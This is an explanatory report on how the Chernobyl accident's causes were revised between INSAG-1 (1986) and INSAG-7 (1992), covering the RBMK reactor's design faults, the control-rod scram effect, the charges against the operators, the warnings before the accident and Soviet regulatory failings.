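# INSAG-7 and the revised causes of the Chernobyl accident, with its use in explaining AI accidents

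## The accident and the 1986 report that blamed the operators

The Chernobyl accident destroyed the fourth reactor of a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency workers died within months, 135,000 people had to leave their homes, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote two reports on the causes. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, mainly blamed the plant's operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, still faulted the operators but shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the institutions behind it.

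The change of verdict is an example of accident attribution, which means deciding which acts, designs and institutions caused an accident and who is responsible for them. Writers on artificial intelligence now use Chernobyl as a comparison, and the meaning of the comparison depends largely on which of the two accounts they have in mind.

### The reactor

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type in which more than 1600 vertical tubes of uranium fuel run through a stack of graphite blocks seven metres high and about twelve across. Water flows up past the fuel and boils, and the steam drives two turbines. At full power the core produced 3200 megawatts (MW) of heat. Accounts of the accident give power levels as heat, not electricity.

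When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Reactivity measures how far this chain reaction is from steady. Power stays constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. How fast power rises depends on the neutrons, well under one per cent of the total, that emerge seconds after the split instead of immediately. As long as the chain reaction needs these late neutrons to keep going, power rises slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Physicists call the late fraction beta and use it as a unit of reactivity. Above one beta, the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, and power rises too fast for control rods to stop it.

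Water in an RBMK cools the fuel and absorbs neutrons, while graphite does most of the slowing of neutrons that the chain reaction requires. When water turns to steam, the core loses an absorber but keeps its graphite, so reactivity can rise. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient measures how reactivity changes as steam increases. In a well-used RBMK core the coefficient was positive, so more power made more steam, which raised power further. Hotter fuel lowers reactivity, and at full power this effect outweighed that of the steam. According to INSAG in 1986, the steam's effect was stronger below about a fifth of full power.

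Xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel as fission products decay, complicates any change of power because it absorbs neutrons very strongly. At high power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms. When operators reduce power, it keeps forming for hours while fewer neutrons are left to destroy it, so it builds up. To keep the reactor running, they must compensate by pulling out control rods.

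The RBMK had 211 control and safety rods, made of material that absorbs neutrons. A scram is the emergency insertion of these rods, which took 18 seconds to travel all the way in from the top of the core. Rods at the very top absorb little until they have travelled some distance, so how quickly a scram takes effect depends on how many rods are already partway in. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) measures the reactivity that the inserted rods suppress, counted in equivalent standard rods. When the ORM is low, nearly all the rods are out and a scram takes effect late.

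The rods themselves also had a fault. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. During a scram, the graphite moved down and pushed this water out, which briefly added reactivity low in the core (the positive scram effect).

### The night of the test

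A nuclear power station must keep cooling its core even when it loses its outside electricity supply. Chernobyl had backup diesel generators, but they took time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the emergency pumps for the 40 to 50 seconds before the generators took over. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too soon, and the engineers now had a new voltage regulator to try. They planned to run the test while unit 4 was being shut down for planned maintenance. Everyone involved regarded it as an electrical experiment, and electrical specialists directed it.

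The staff began to lower the reactor's power at 01:00 on 25 April. The grid dispatcher then halted the reduction, and according to INSAG-7 the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. The reduction resumed at 23:10, close to a change of shift.

At 00:28 on 26 April, during a transfer from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped to 30 MW, about one per cent of full power. In 1986 INSAG attributed the drop to an operator's mistake, but it withdrew that claim in 1992. Because xenon was accumulating, the staff could raise the power again only by withdrawing control rods, and by 01:00 they had stabilised the reactor at 200 MW. They went ahead with the test, although its programme called for at least 700 MW.

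The operators started two more circulation pumps, at 01:03 and 01:07, so that four would still be running after the four on the coasting turbine had slowed. So much flow at such low power left hardly any steam in the core. This lowered reactivity, and the operators had to withdraw more rods to compensate. They also greatly increased the feedwater to restore the water level in the steam drums, which had the same effect. The Soviet experts estimated that by 01:22:30 the ORM had fallen to between six and eight rods, no more than half the permitted minimum.

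At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the eight pumps slowed, the flow through the core fell, the water boiled more readily, and power began to rise slowly. At 01:23:40 the shift foreman ordered the emergency shutdown, and an operator pressed the AZ-5 button. The rods started down but stopped before reaching the bottom. Within three seconds the power had passed 530 MW, and by Soviet calculations it reached a hundred times full power a second later. Fuel broke into fragments, which turned the surrounding water to steam, and the pressure lifted the cover plate over the core and tore the fuel channels apart. People outside saw two explosions at about 01:24.

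### The Soviet account in Vienna

Nearly everything the outside world learned in 1986 about those last minutes came from the Soviet Union, which had an interest in how the accident was explained. More than 500 experts from 62 countries attended the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. According to *Physics Today*'s *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the Soviet Union sent 28 specialists under Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which had been scientific adviser on the RBMK. They brought a long working document by Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986), *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*. It had 23 authors, including Legasov, and drew on material from Kurchatov and from the institute that had designed the reactor.

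The operators had no comparable opportunity to give their account. Aleksandr Akimov, who led the shift, and Leonid Toptunov, who was at the reactor controls, had died. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, was in hospital in critical condition in early July. The working document drew on interviews with staff but gave its own interpretation of their answers.

Abagyan and colleagues listed six dangerous violations by the staff and gave as the prime cause "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". They disclosed the positive void coefficient but said it came into play only because the staff had taken the reactor into a state that the rules forbade. The designers had provided no protection against such a combination of violations because they thought it impossible. Legasov was blunter in person. The Christian Science Monitor's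 *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* quotes him on "a tremendous psychological mistake" by the designers and reports that he pointed to several weaknesses in the design. But the mistake he meant was their failure to foresee what operators might do.

The finding that the accident was improbable was convenient. If the disaster required a highly unlikely run of misconduct, the designers had an excuse for not guarding against it, and the other RBMKs could keep running. Legasov himself insisted, in Time's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, that a recurrence was improbable. The claim's convenience did not make it false, but nobody outside the Soviet Union had the means to test it.

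The Soviet leadership had already heard a fuller version. Working notes of the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1986) cover a 3 July session of the Communist Party's ruling committee, at which Boris Shcherbina, a deputy head of government, presented the findings of the official commission of inquiry. He named crude violations by the staff and serious flaws in the reactor, and ranked the staff's mistakes first, the same ranking later given in Vienna. But he also said that the rods could strengthen the reaction when they first entered the core. He held the design institute and Kurchatov partly responsible, and he passed on an expert group's warning that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized".

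The working document for Vienna drew on the same commission's conclusions, but its chapter on causes omits the rod fault. The fault appears only in a list of planned repairs, where Abagyan and colleagues wrote that keeping every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core would make the protection system act faster and prevent a continuing rise in reactivity in the lower part of the core as the rods came down. Someone who already knew about the fault could have recognised it there, but INSAG evidently did not. INSAG-1 includes the same repair but explains it as a way to prevent operators from running with too few rods inserted.

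### Why INSAG accepted it

INSAG wrote its report in a week, from 30 August to 5 September 1986, because the IAEA's director general wanted it before his board met that month. Its only evidence on the accident was the Soviet documents and what the Soviet experts added in conversation. Five people who had helped write the working document, including Abagyan, advised INSAG during the drafting, and the IAEA's catalogue lists the published version as an "agreed report" prepared jointly with the Soviet team. INSAG concluded that errors and wilful violations of procedure were the major factors, and that the root cause lay in the "human element".

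The reconstruction of the accident was less certain than its second-by-second timeline suggests. During the test, the station's computer recorded at high frequency only the quantities relevant to the electrical experiment. Abagyan and colleagues therefore reconstructed the final minutes with a mathematical model, using printouts, instrument readings and the staff's answers to questions. They compared the model's output with the recordings from 01:19 onwards and found the match highly satisfactory.

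That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that reproduces four minutes of unstable running may still have the wrong mechanism for the seconds after the shutdown button was pressed, when almost all the rods moved down together from the top. The authors themselves wrote that any estimate of what the rods would do was extremely sensitive to how power was distributed from top to bottom of the core, which the instruments measured badly at such low power. They said it would take a vast number of trial calculations to be confident that any version was right or wrong. The size of the positive scram effect depends on this same distribution.

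INSAG-7 explains that INSAG had accepted the Soviet account because it was plausible. The Soviet analysts had fitted their model to plant data that were "sparse and inaccurate", and INSAG had no evidence to judge whether the rules the operators were said to have broken suited the reactor. Its members knew that other explanations were possible but did not try to develop any, an omission they had already admitted in 1986. INSAG added that its first account would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the features of the control rods.

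How the Soviet experts presented their account probably helped too. INSAG praised them as frank and open, and on many matters they were. Because they admitted to appalling discipline at one of their own plants, they did not seem to be holding anything back.

INSAG-1 is nonetheless more cautious than its verdict suggests. It called its conclusions provisional and said it would be "surprising indeed" if a report produced so fast proved correct in every detail. It asked for many more simulations, with different plant data and operator actions. It was also a little wary of the Soviet statement that 100 reactor-years of RBMK operation had produced no precursor to the accident, and remarked that the Soviet experts might use "precursor" differently from others.

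INSAG-1's first lesson was that designers should make nuclear plants "as far as possible invulnerable" to operators' mistakes and intentional rule-breaking, which fits poorly with the blame the report placed on the staff. The report added that automatic safety systems must act as soon as a plant is in serious danger, and that Chernobyl's shutdown system had not met this requirement. If a design ought to withstand misconduct, one that fails to do so is at fault whatever the operators did. INSAG therefore had grounds to rank the causes differently by September 1986, but it had no physical reason to suspect that the shutdown system had done harm and not just acted too late.

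In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted six men, all from the plant and none from the institutes that had designed the reactor. Director Viktor Bryukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and Dyatlov each received ten years, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp*, and the other three received between two and five. The convictions add little independent support to the account given in Vienna, because the court heard a lengthy report from a government investigating commission on its opening day, according to the same newspaper's *6 Go on Trial in Chernobyl Disaster*, and the authorities kept foreign reporters out of most of the sessions.

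## What calculations and measurements showed about the reactor

About two months after the court convicted the plant's staff, Soviet experts acknowledged at an IAEA conference in Vienna that the reactor's emergency shutdown could add reactivity. Analysts in other countries had already proposed this because they could not otherwise make sense of the published account of the accident.

In 1986 the Soviet delegation supplied data on the rods, the power level, the water flow and the distribution of power in the core, and foreign groups used them to build their own models. According to INSAG-7, the distribution of power caused difficulty because it had two peaks, one in the upper part of the core and one in the lower part. Fuel near the top and bottom had burnt less than fuel in the middle, and less-burnt fuel has a smaller void coefficient. Some analysts therefore found that steam added too little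 reactivity to reproduce the published surge. They looked for another source of reactivity and found the control rods. When they included both the rods and the steam, they got a surge comparable with the one described in Vienna.

Most of the technical detail in INSAG-7 comes from two 1991 Soviet reports, which it prints as annexes. A commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, wrote the first. A working group led by Abagyan wrote the second, and its members included the heads of the Kurchatov Institute and of the institute that designed the reactor.

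According to the Shteynberg Commission, some Soviet specialists suspected the rods almost at once. On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director that the rods and the void coefficient were to blame. He repeated this in a letter to the country's leaders on 9 May. Later that year the institute compared 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes and failing pumps, with the plant's recorded data. Only the effect of the rods was consistent with the data. This kind of elimination works only if the right explanation is on the list, but it does not require calculating the exact size of the surge.

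### How a shutdown could add reactivity

When a rod was fully withdrawn, its absorbing part sat above the seven-metre core. The section of its channel inside the core held 1.25 metres of water at the top, about 4.5 metres of graphite (the displacer) in the middle and 1.25 metres of water at the bottom.

On a scram signal, the absorber and its graphite displacer moved down together at 0.4 metres a second. The absorber began to capture neutrons as it entered the top of the core, while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction in the lowest part of the core grew stronger. The graphite needed about three seconds to fill the bottom 1.25 metres. The absorber needed about 14 seconds to reach the same region, and 18 to go all the way in.

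In a small core, the loss of reactivity at the top might have cancelled the gain at the bottom. The RBMK's core was so large that, just before the accident, its upper and lower halves were running almost independently, with a band of xenon between them. The Commission cited calculations in which a layer only 0.7 to 2 metres high, depending on the reactor's state, could sustain a chain reaction. In the Abagyan group's models, reactivity fell for the first second as the absorbers entered, then rose as the power shifted towards the bottom.

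The Commission described how this local surge could have destroyed the reactor. Japanese experiments on similar fuel had found that it starts to disintegrate when it holds about 220 calories of heat per gram and explodes into small pieces at 320. Fuel in some channels passed such limits and broke up, and the water around it turned to steam, which added reactivity over a widening area. The space around the core could vent the steam from only two burst channels at once. In the Commission's view, serious damage to three or four fuel assemblies was enough to shift the reactor's upper structure and jam the rods about halfway down. It said that this later part of its account was not based on calculations.

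### How much steam could add

The effect of steam on reactivity depended heavily on how long the fuel had been in use. INSAG-7 gives the void coefficient as −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of void for a fresh core, and +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ once the plant had reached its steady pattern of refuelling. Losing all the water would lower reactivity by 2 beta in a fresh core but raise it by 4 to 5 beta in the steady refuelling state. According to INSAG, the design papers gave a negative coefficient for both states.

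The change happened partly because the staff removed extra absorbers as the fuel burnt, so the water accounted for a larger share of the absorption. A fresh core contained about 240 of these absorbers to limit the new fuel's reactivity, and Unit 4 had one left on the night of the accident.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. If 100 percentage points of void add 0.020 to 0.025 of reactivity, and this equals 4 to 5 beta, then one beta is about 0.005. With a coefficient in the middle of the range, 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, the void needed to add one beta, the limit of control, is

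0.005 ÷ 0.000225 ≈ 22 percentage points.

The calculation is only a linear illustration that treats the steam as evenly spread through the core and ignores other feedbacks, such as the loss of reactivity as fuel heats up. But the core held hardly any steam before the test, so a rise several times larger than this was possible.

Soviet plants had been measuring the effect since 1973. The Commission reported that at Leningrad's first unit it rose from −0.22 beta with 211 extra absorbers in the core to +5.1 beta with 32. The first two units at Chernobyl reached +4.9 and +5.3 beta. The designers' analysis of a major leak, however, had predicted that reactivity would rise to 2 beta and then fall below zero as the water disappeared, so that the reactor would shut itself down.

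The Commission also wrote that the designers had expected a high positive coefficient in well-used cores and accepted it to get more energy from the fuel. This is hard to reconcile with INSAG's statement about the design papers, unless the two bodies relied on different documents. All the measurements came from reactors running above half power. The Commission found no measurements or calculations for the lower power levels at which the accident happened.

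### How the number of inserted rods mattered

The Commission also reported a calculation of what a scram would do at different values of the ORM, the reactivity suppressed by inserted control rods. The institute that had designed the reactor made this calculation in 1986, after the accident.

| ORM, in equivalent rods | Calculated effect of a scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong reduction in reactivity |
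| 15, the permitted minimum | Reduction of less than one beta in the first six seconds |
| 7, close to the estimate for the accident | Increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

Eight seconds was too long, because instruments signalled a burst fuel channel nine seconds after the operator pressed the button. The result also reflects badly on the designers, because even a crew that kept exactly to the minimum of 15 would have had a weak shutdown system for six seconds. The calculation is unlikely to exaggerate the fault, since it came from the designers' own institute.

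The ORM is nevertheless a poor guide to whether a scram will work. A value of 15 could mean 15 rods fully inserted and the rest fully withdrawn, or many more rods partly inserted. INSAG pointed out that a rod helps in a sudden surge only if its tip is already where moving it slightly makes it absorb many more neutrons. The ORM was also hard to determine. From the readings recorded at 01:22:30, analysts calculated an ORM of 1.9 rods when they assumed a standard vertical distribution of power, and six to eight when they used the measured one.

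### The dispute over the trigger

These findings do not establish what started the surge. The Abagyan group simulated the insertion of all the rods in three models of the core. Power rose to about 3.5 times its initial value in one model, 9 times in another and 80 times in the third. All three models were very sensitive to the starting conditions. The Commission found the same sensitivity in the calculation it trusted most, where varying the initial power distribution by 20 per cent changed the number of fuel assemblies reaching the point of destruction from 5 to 40.

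The models' results agreed much better on the effect of the remedy. After the accident, engineers put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each core, replaced the rods and raised the ORM. When the Abagyan group entered the new values, the reactor shut down quickly in every model. This is good evidence that the group had identified the dangerous features, although it does not show that they had found every cause of the accident.

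The design institute argued in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, such as failing pumps or steam entering the core from below, must have contributed. The Commission rejected this argument because the institute could not vouch for the accuracy of its methods, and because nobody had published calculations supporting the alternatives in four years of investigation. It concluded that pressing the shutdown button began the accident. INSAG was more cautious, writing that the start of the surge was not known for certain, that steam had probably added some reactivity as the pumps slowed, and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor".

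Anatoly Dyatlov, who had run the test and gone to prison for it, found this unacceptable. In a September 1995 article for the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI), he argued that the shutdown itself had destroyed the reactor and that the test had nothing to do with it. He had an interest in that conclusion, but he praised the factual material in the two annexes, which can be used to check his claims.

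According to the Soviet account of 1986, power rose slowly during the test, before anyone pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov denied this. He wrote that the flow of water fell by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds, and that the extra steam added about 24 × 10⁻⁵ of reactivity, roughly a twentieth of a beta, which the automatic control rods could easily offset. The Commission put the fall in flow at 10 to 15 per cent and also called the added reactivity negligible. It found no rise in power and cited a signal, logged almost continuously until 01:23:30, during which the automatic rods could not have moved inwards. Dyatlov's case is therefore strong, but the signal ended ten seconds before the shutdown and cannot by itself rule out a rise in power during those seconds.

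INSAG left open whether the pumps had begun to circulate a mixture of steam and water, or had stopped pumping because water was boiling inside them (cavitation). Dyatlov accused it of reviving a discredited theory. The Commission cited a study by the pumps' designers, who found that the margin against cavitation was lowest at 01:23:00 but still sufficient. The plant's computer recorded a sharp drop in flow only at 01:23:47, four seconds after the first alarms for excessive power. This order suggests that the power surge disrupted the flow, as Dyatlov said, rather than the reverse.

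**Boiling in the core.** Water entered the core only slightly below its boiling point, a condition engineers call low subcooling. INSAG concluded that boiling had begun at or near the bottom of the core. Dyatlov replied that the strong flow raised the pressure at the inlet, and with it the boiling point, so boiling began only near the top. The Commission also concluded that there was steam only in the upper part of the core. It put the subcooling at 3°C, while Dyatlov put it at about 1°C.

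Dyatlov went too far when he wrote that subcooling had no bearing on the accident. The Commission explained that, because the water was so close to boiling, even a small increase in power could produce much more additional steam in the lower part of the core than in the upper part. The rods raised the power in the lower part. The Abagyan group also concluded that the low subcooling had made the surge considerably worse.

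INSAG wrote that the low operating reactivity margin (ORM) had an extreme effect on the void coefficient. Dyatlov calculated that the drop from 15 rods to 8 had raised the reactivity available from steam by only 0.14 percentage points, when it was already 2.5 to 3%. The Commission put the void effect at close to 5 beta in well-used cores even with an authorised ORM of 26 to 30 rods, which supports him. But his calculation leaves out the effect of the ORM on the shutdown. According to the design institute, a scram would have been weak with 15 rods and would have added reactivity with 7. Dyatlov replied that properly designed rods would never add reactivity, whatever their position. That is a fair criticism of the design, but it does not make the number of withdrawn rods irrelevant to the accident.

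Dyatlov also objected to INSAG's statement that the fast power coefficient, the immediate change in reactivity when power changes, had stayed negative in normal operation. He accepted this for full power only. The Commission reported measurements above half power in which the coefficient became positive as the void effect approached 5 beta. The operators had therefore not created this instability by letting the ORM fall.

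**The timing of the alarms.** The computer logged the shutdown signal at 01:23:40 and the alarms for high and fast-rising power at 01:23:43. According to the Abagyan group, none of its models produced a large enough surge so soon. Dyatlov pointed out that the computer recorded whole seconds, so the true interval could have been almost four seconds, and he thought one of the group's own graphs fitted that interval. His arithmetic is correct, and another record shows the button being pressed at 01:23:39. The two annexes disagree about the mismatch, because the Commission wrote that a 1989 calculation involving one of the same institutes was consistent with the alarms. The mismatch is too uncertain to be strong evidence against the rod explanation, but the models were not good enough to prove it.

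The Commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov said it was because the work was finished and the staff wanted to shut the reactor down. He wrote that the control room was calm, and named two other witnesses. Dyatlov was an interested party giving his account nine years later, but it agrees with the Commission's finding that no reading required the staff to intervene before the shutdown.

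### Whether the last step matters

INSAG declined to choose between the explanations, arguing that "it does not really matter" whether the rods were what finally destroyed the reactor, because the fault existed and could have caused the accident. It said other weaknesses could also have caused it, such as a pump failure or a broken fuel channel. The Commission cited a calculation that a large leak in the cooling circuit could have been just as serious. Dyatlov disputed the fuel channel example, arguing that one or two broken channels would let more water into the core and so reduce reactivity.

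The argument is sound for judging the design, because a shutdown system that can add reactivity is unacceptable even if it did no harm that night. It is mostly sound for repairing other RBMKs too, because engineers must remove every known fault that could destroy a reactor. For repairs, it would fail only if the accident had needed another cause that nobody had identified, as the design institute believed.

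How the operators should be judged depends partly on whether the test had already set off a surge before the shutdown. If it had, the shutdown was a late attempt to stop the surge. If the reactor was steady, the operator used the emergency system for its intended purpose and the system destroyed the reactor. In that case, the staff would still be responsible for withdrawing too many rods, but calling off the test at the last moment would not have prevented the accident. The Commission thought it likely, subject to further study, that any use of the emergency shutdown from about 00:30 would have damaged the core.

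## What rule books and incident records showed, and what INSAG-7 concluded

Investigators needed documents rather than calculations to establish whether the operators had broken the rules, and whether anyone had known about the reactor's faults before the accident. They needed the plant's operating procedures, the test programme, the Soviet safety regulations and old correspondence between institutes. In 1986 INSAG had relied on the Soviet experts' account of what the rules required.

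Most of these documents reached INSAG through the Shteynberg Commission, chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. About thirty years after INSAG-7 appeared, he told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute and the institute that designed the reactor had refused to give his team the recorded data and operating logs. The deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court then let the team use evidence from the criminal case against the plant's staff, including papers contaminated with radioactive material. This evidence helped to clear the staff of several charges.

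### The charges against the operators

The table compares the main charges of 1986 with the findings of INSAG-7 and the Commission.

| Charge in 1986 | What the documents showed | Did the act matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 MW | No rule forbade it, but the test programme called for at least 700 MW | Yes. Low power made the reactor less stable |
| Disconnecting the emergency core cooling | The test programme required it and the chief engineer approved it. INSAG and the Commission disagreed on whether it broke the rules | No |
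| Blocking the signal that would shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped | The rules required this at low power | No. The signal might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Disabling the protection linked to the steam drums | Staff failed to reset the low-water trip, which was a breach, but it still worked at a lower water level. The rules allowed their change to the pressure setting | No |
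| Running eight pumps | No document forbade it, but the flow through some pumps exceeded the limit | Disputed |
| Running with too low an operating reactivity margin (ORM) | Staff broke the 15-rod minimum | Yes, for reasons the rules did not explain |

The operating procedures told staff to bring the reactor down to 200 to 300 MW after certain automatic power reductions, and they set no limit on how long it could run at minimum power. The supposed ban on running below 700 MW came from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. The Commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, but nobody had done the studies needed to check this.

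The Commission called the disconnection of the emergency cooling system a breach, citing a procedure that required the system to be ready once the cooling circuit was hotter than 100°C. Another procedure let the chief engineer switch off the system's automatic start, and INSAG accepted that the chief engineer could authorise the disconnection. But INSAG criticised the staff more harshly than the Commission did for leaving the system disconnected for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power. Both bodies agreed that the disconnection had no effect on the accident.

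INSAG and the Commission also differed over the pumps. INSAG said that running with the water so close to boiling could by itself have led to a destructive accident. The Commission attributed the near-boiling water mainly to the low power, and thought that the extra flow from the pumps had, if anything, hindered the power surge.

The staff did breach the ORM limit, and the breach was serious. At 07:10 on 25 April the ORM stood at 13.2 rods. The procedures required an immediate shutdown at 15, but the staff kept the reactor running. An operator had noted in the log that the computer's figure was unreliable because it left out 12 automatic rods, but the Commission still assumed that the breach was deliberate. It also said that this first breach did not cause the accident, presumably because the ORM had recovered to 26 rods by 23:10. However, if the staff had shut the reactor down that morning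 as required, they would not have run the test that night.

The ORM fell below the limit again before the test. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know its value by then. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The procedures treated the ORM as a way to keep power evenly distributed, and their section on planned shutdowns did not mention it. A safety report for later units at Chernobyl even set the minimum at 10 rods. A crew should keep to a limit even without knowing the reason for it, but the designers could not reasonably rely on a number the crew could not read quickly.

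The rules were also unclear about whether the staff could raise the power again after it collapsed at 00:28. The procedures defined a short shutdown as a reduction of power to zero, without saying whether this meant heat output or the neutron reading. Heat output had fallen to about 30 MW, while the neutron recorder showed zero for about five minutes. The staff could raise the power again if this counted only as a power reduction. If it counted as a shutdown, they could restart only if the ORM had been at least 30 rods beforehand, and the last recorded value was 26. The Commission thought the drop and recovery were largely to blame for the severity of the accident, but it could not say whether the staff had acted correctly.

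The Commission also described how a crew could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule. Suppose a reactor is at full power with an ORM of 26 rods when an automatic system cuts the power to 200–300 MW. Xenon builds up, and after about an hour the ORM falls below 15. The procedures then require an immediate shutdown, which could set off the same events as on 26 April. This case shows that obeying the rules was not enough to keep a crew out of danger, though the Commission gave no calculation to prove that an accident would have followed.

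### The warnings before 1986

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first unit of the Leningrad plant released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The Shteynberg Commission found this unconvincing because in May 1976 a ministry commission asked for urgent work on how the reactor would behave if steam suddenly increased in the core, and the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system. RBMKs received such a system only after the Chernobyl accident. The Leningrad staff had also been running the reactor with an ORM well below 15 rods, so the case involved questionable operation as well as a dangerous design. Nobody told the people in charge of running other RBMKs what had really caused the Leningrad accident.

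In 1980 a study by the design institute listed conditions that made the reactor harder to control or less stable. They included high water flow, a low ORM, well-used fuel and low power, all of which were present at Unit 4 on the night of the accident. The study later informed the safety analysis for new units at Chernobyl, but the operating rules for Unit 4 still set no lower limit on power.

INSAG also named a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl's first unit as a sign of major weaknesses in RBMKs. It gave no details, so this failure is much weaker evidence than the Leningrad accident. INSAG said the two accidents had led to very limited changes at most.

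The clearest warning came in November and December 1983, when engineers starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, measured the rod fault, which meant that a shutdown could at first add reactivity. Unit 4 exploded less than two and a half years later. The commissions overseeing the two start-ups proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw and redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath them.

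On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a shutdown after a reduction to half power might add reactivity. It expected a fuller analysis to reveal "other dangerous situations". In February 1984 the design institute told other organisations and every RBMK plant that it intended to limit fully withdrawn rods to 150, with the rest at least half a metre inside the core. The limit never entered the operating procedures, and the designers did not change the rods. According to INSAG, people widely believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

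The proposed restriction was weak. The Commission calculated that a crew could have complied with it with an ORM of only three to five rods. A hardware change would have been more reliable, and the chief designer had proposed one as early as 1977. On a shutdown signal, short rods would have entered the core from below and offset the added reactivity there. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never received this change.

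Letters and measurements from before the accident are better evidence than later recollections. They show that the responsible institutes knew about the fault and considered it dangerous, but not that they expected it to destroy a reactor. The Commission concluded that the designers had not calculated the possible consequences. It is also unclear how much people at the plant knew. The Commission wrote that operating staff had no idea that the shutdown system depended on the ORM, yet the design institute had written to every RBMK plant. Neither the Commission nor INSAG explained what Chernobyl's managers did with the letter.

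### The design and the regulator

The Commission also found that the reactor's design breached nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety regulations and similar requirements in the 1973 general safety provisions. One article allowed a reactor in which rising power could add reactivity only if the designers guaranteed and "explicitly proved" its safety, which they had not done. Another required warning signals as important quantities approached dangerous values, but the reactor had no such signal for the ORM. A third required the emergency buttons to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably.

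The regulations also required designers to list every departure from them and get the regulator's permission. The design documents for Unit 4 listed none. Because the reactor officially complied, nobody worked out measures to compensate for the breaches, and the staff had operating procedures written for a safer reactor than theirs.

Three state bodies approved the plant's safety report in 1975. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for the reactor's design. The Soviet Union had no nuclear energy law, and no organisation bore full responsibility for the safety of a plant. The Commission described the result as "dangerous facilities for which no one is responsible".

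Economic pressure helps explain why the authorities accepted such a reactor. In 1967 planners compared three types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly to export more oil and gas, but could not mass-produce the pressure vessels its other main reactor type needed. He offered this explanation as his own opinion, but it fits the planning record.

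### The two Soviet reports and their authors

People with interests in the outcome wrote both Soviet reports. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, and his Commission reported to the regulator. The Commission's findings spared his former colleagues some of the blame, and its call for a regulator with legal powers and more money suited the body that had appointed it. In the Abagyan group, the heads of the Kurchatov and design institutes had reason to protect the reactor's reputation and keep the other RBMKs running.

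These interests show in what each group included. The Commission examined the rules in force when the authorities approved Unit 4 and listed each breach. The Abagyan group wrote that the unit followed the codes of the late 1960s and early 1970s and that the authorities approved it in the normal way. It did not discuss the 1983 measurements. It also suggested that plant managers should have cleared changes affecting nuclear safety with outside bodies, but the Commission found that the regulations did not require them to submit this kind of test for approval.

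Both groups nevertheless made admissions against their own interests. The Commission's opening summary states that staff mistakes initiated the accident, and the report lists four breaches of procedure. The Abagyan group named the reactor's physical characteristics and the design of its control rods as main causes, along with the unauthorised state the staff had put it in. These admissions carry more weight than either group's defence of its own side. Shteynberg later said that the two reports did not differ in principle, which is true of the main physical causes but not of the reactor's compliance with the regulations.

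The groups overlapped. V. A. Petrov belonged to both, and Shteynberg and Abagyan both sat on the working group that helped INSAG revise its report. Although Abagyan's name is on the 1986 Vienna document, he was one of eight Energy Ministry experts who in May of that year had blamed the accident on several causes, including "fundamentally faulty" control rods. According to the Commission, a scientific council chaired by the Kurchatov Institute's director gave too little weight in June to calculations pointing to the design, and blamed the accident solely on staff errors. INSAG still depended on Soviet sources in 1992, but it could now compare accounts from people with opposing interests.

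### INSAG-7's verdict

INSAG-7 traced the accident to the reactor's design, the operators' conduct and the wider Soviet system for managing and regulating nuclear safety. It said it was necessary to "shift the balance of perception" towards design defects and to recognise the problems that institutions had created. It added that "in many respects the actions of the operators were unsatisfactory".

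INSAG concluded that three factors together caused the accident: the reactor's physical characteristics, the design of its control elements, and the fact that the staff had brought the reactor into a state that no procedure specified and no independent safety body had investigated. It considered the physical characteristics the most important. The Abagyan group used similar wording but called the reactor's state "unauthorized", which puts the fault on the staff. INSAG's wording also puts fault on the people who had never studied what would happen in that state.

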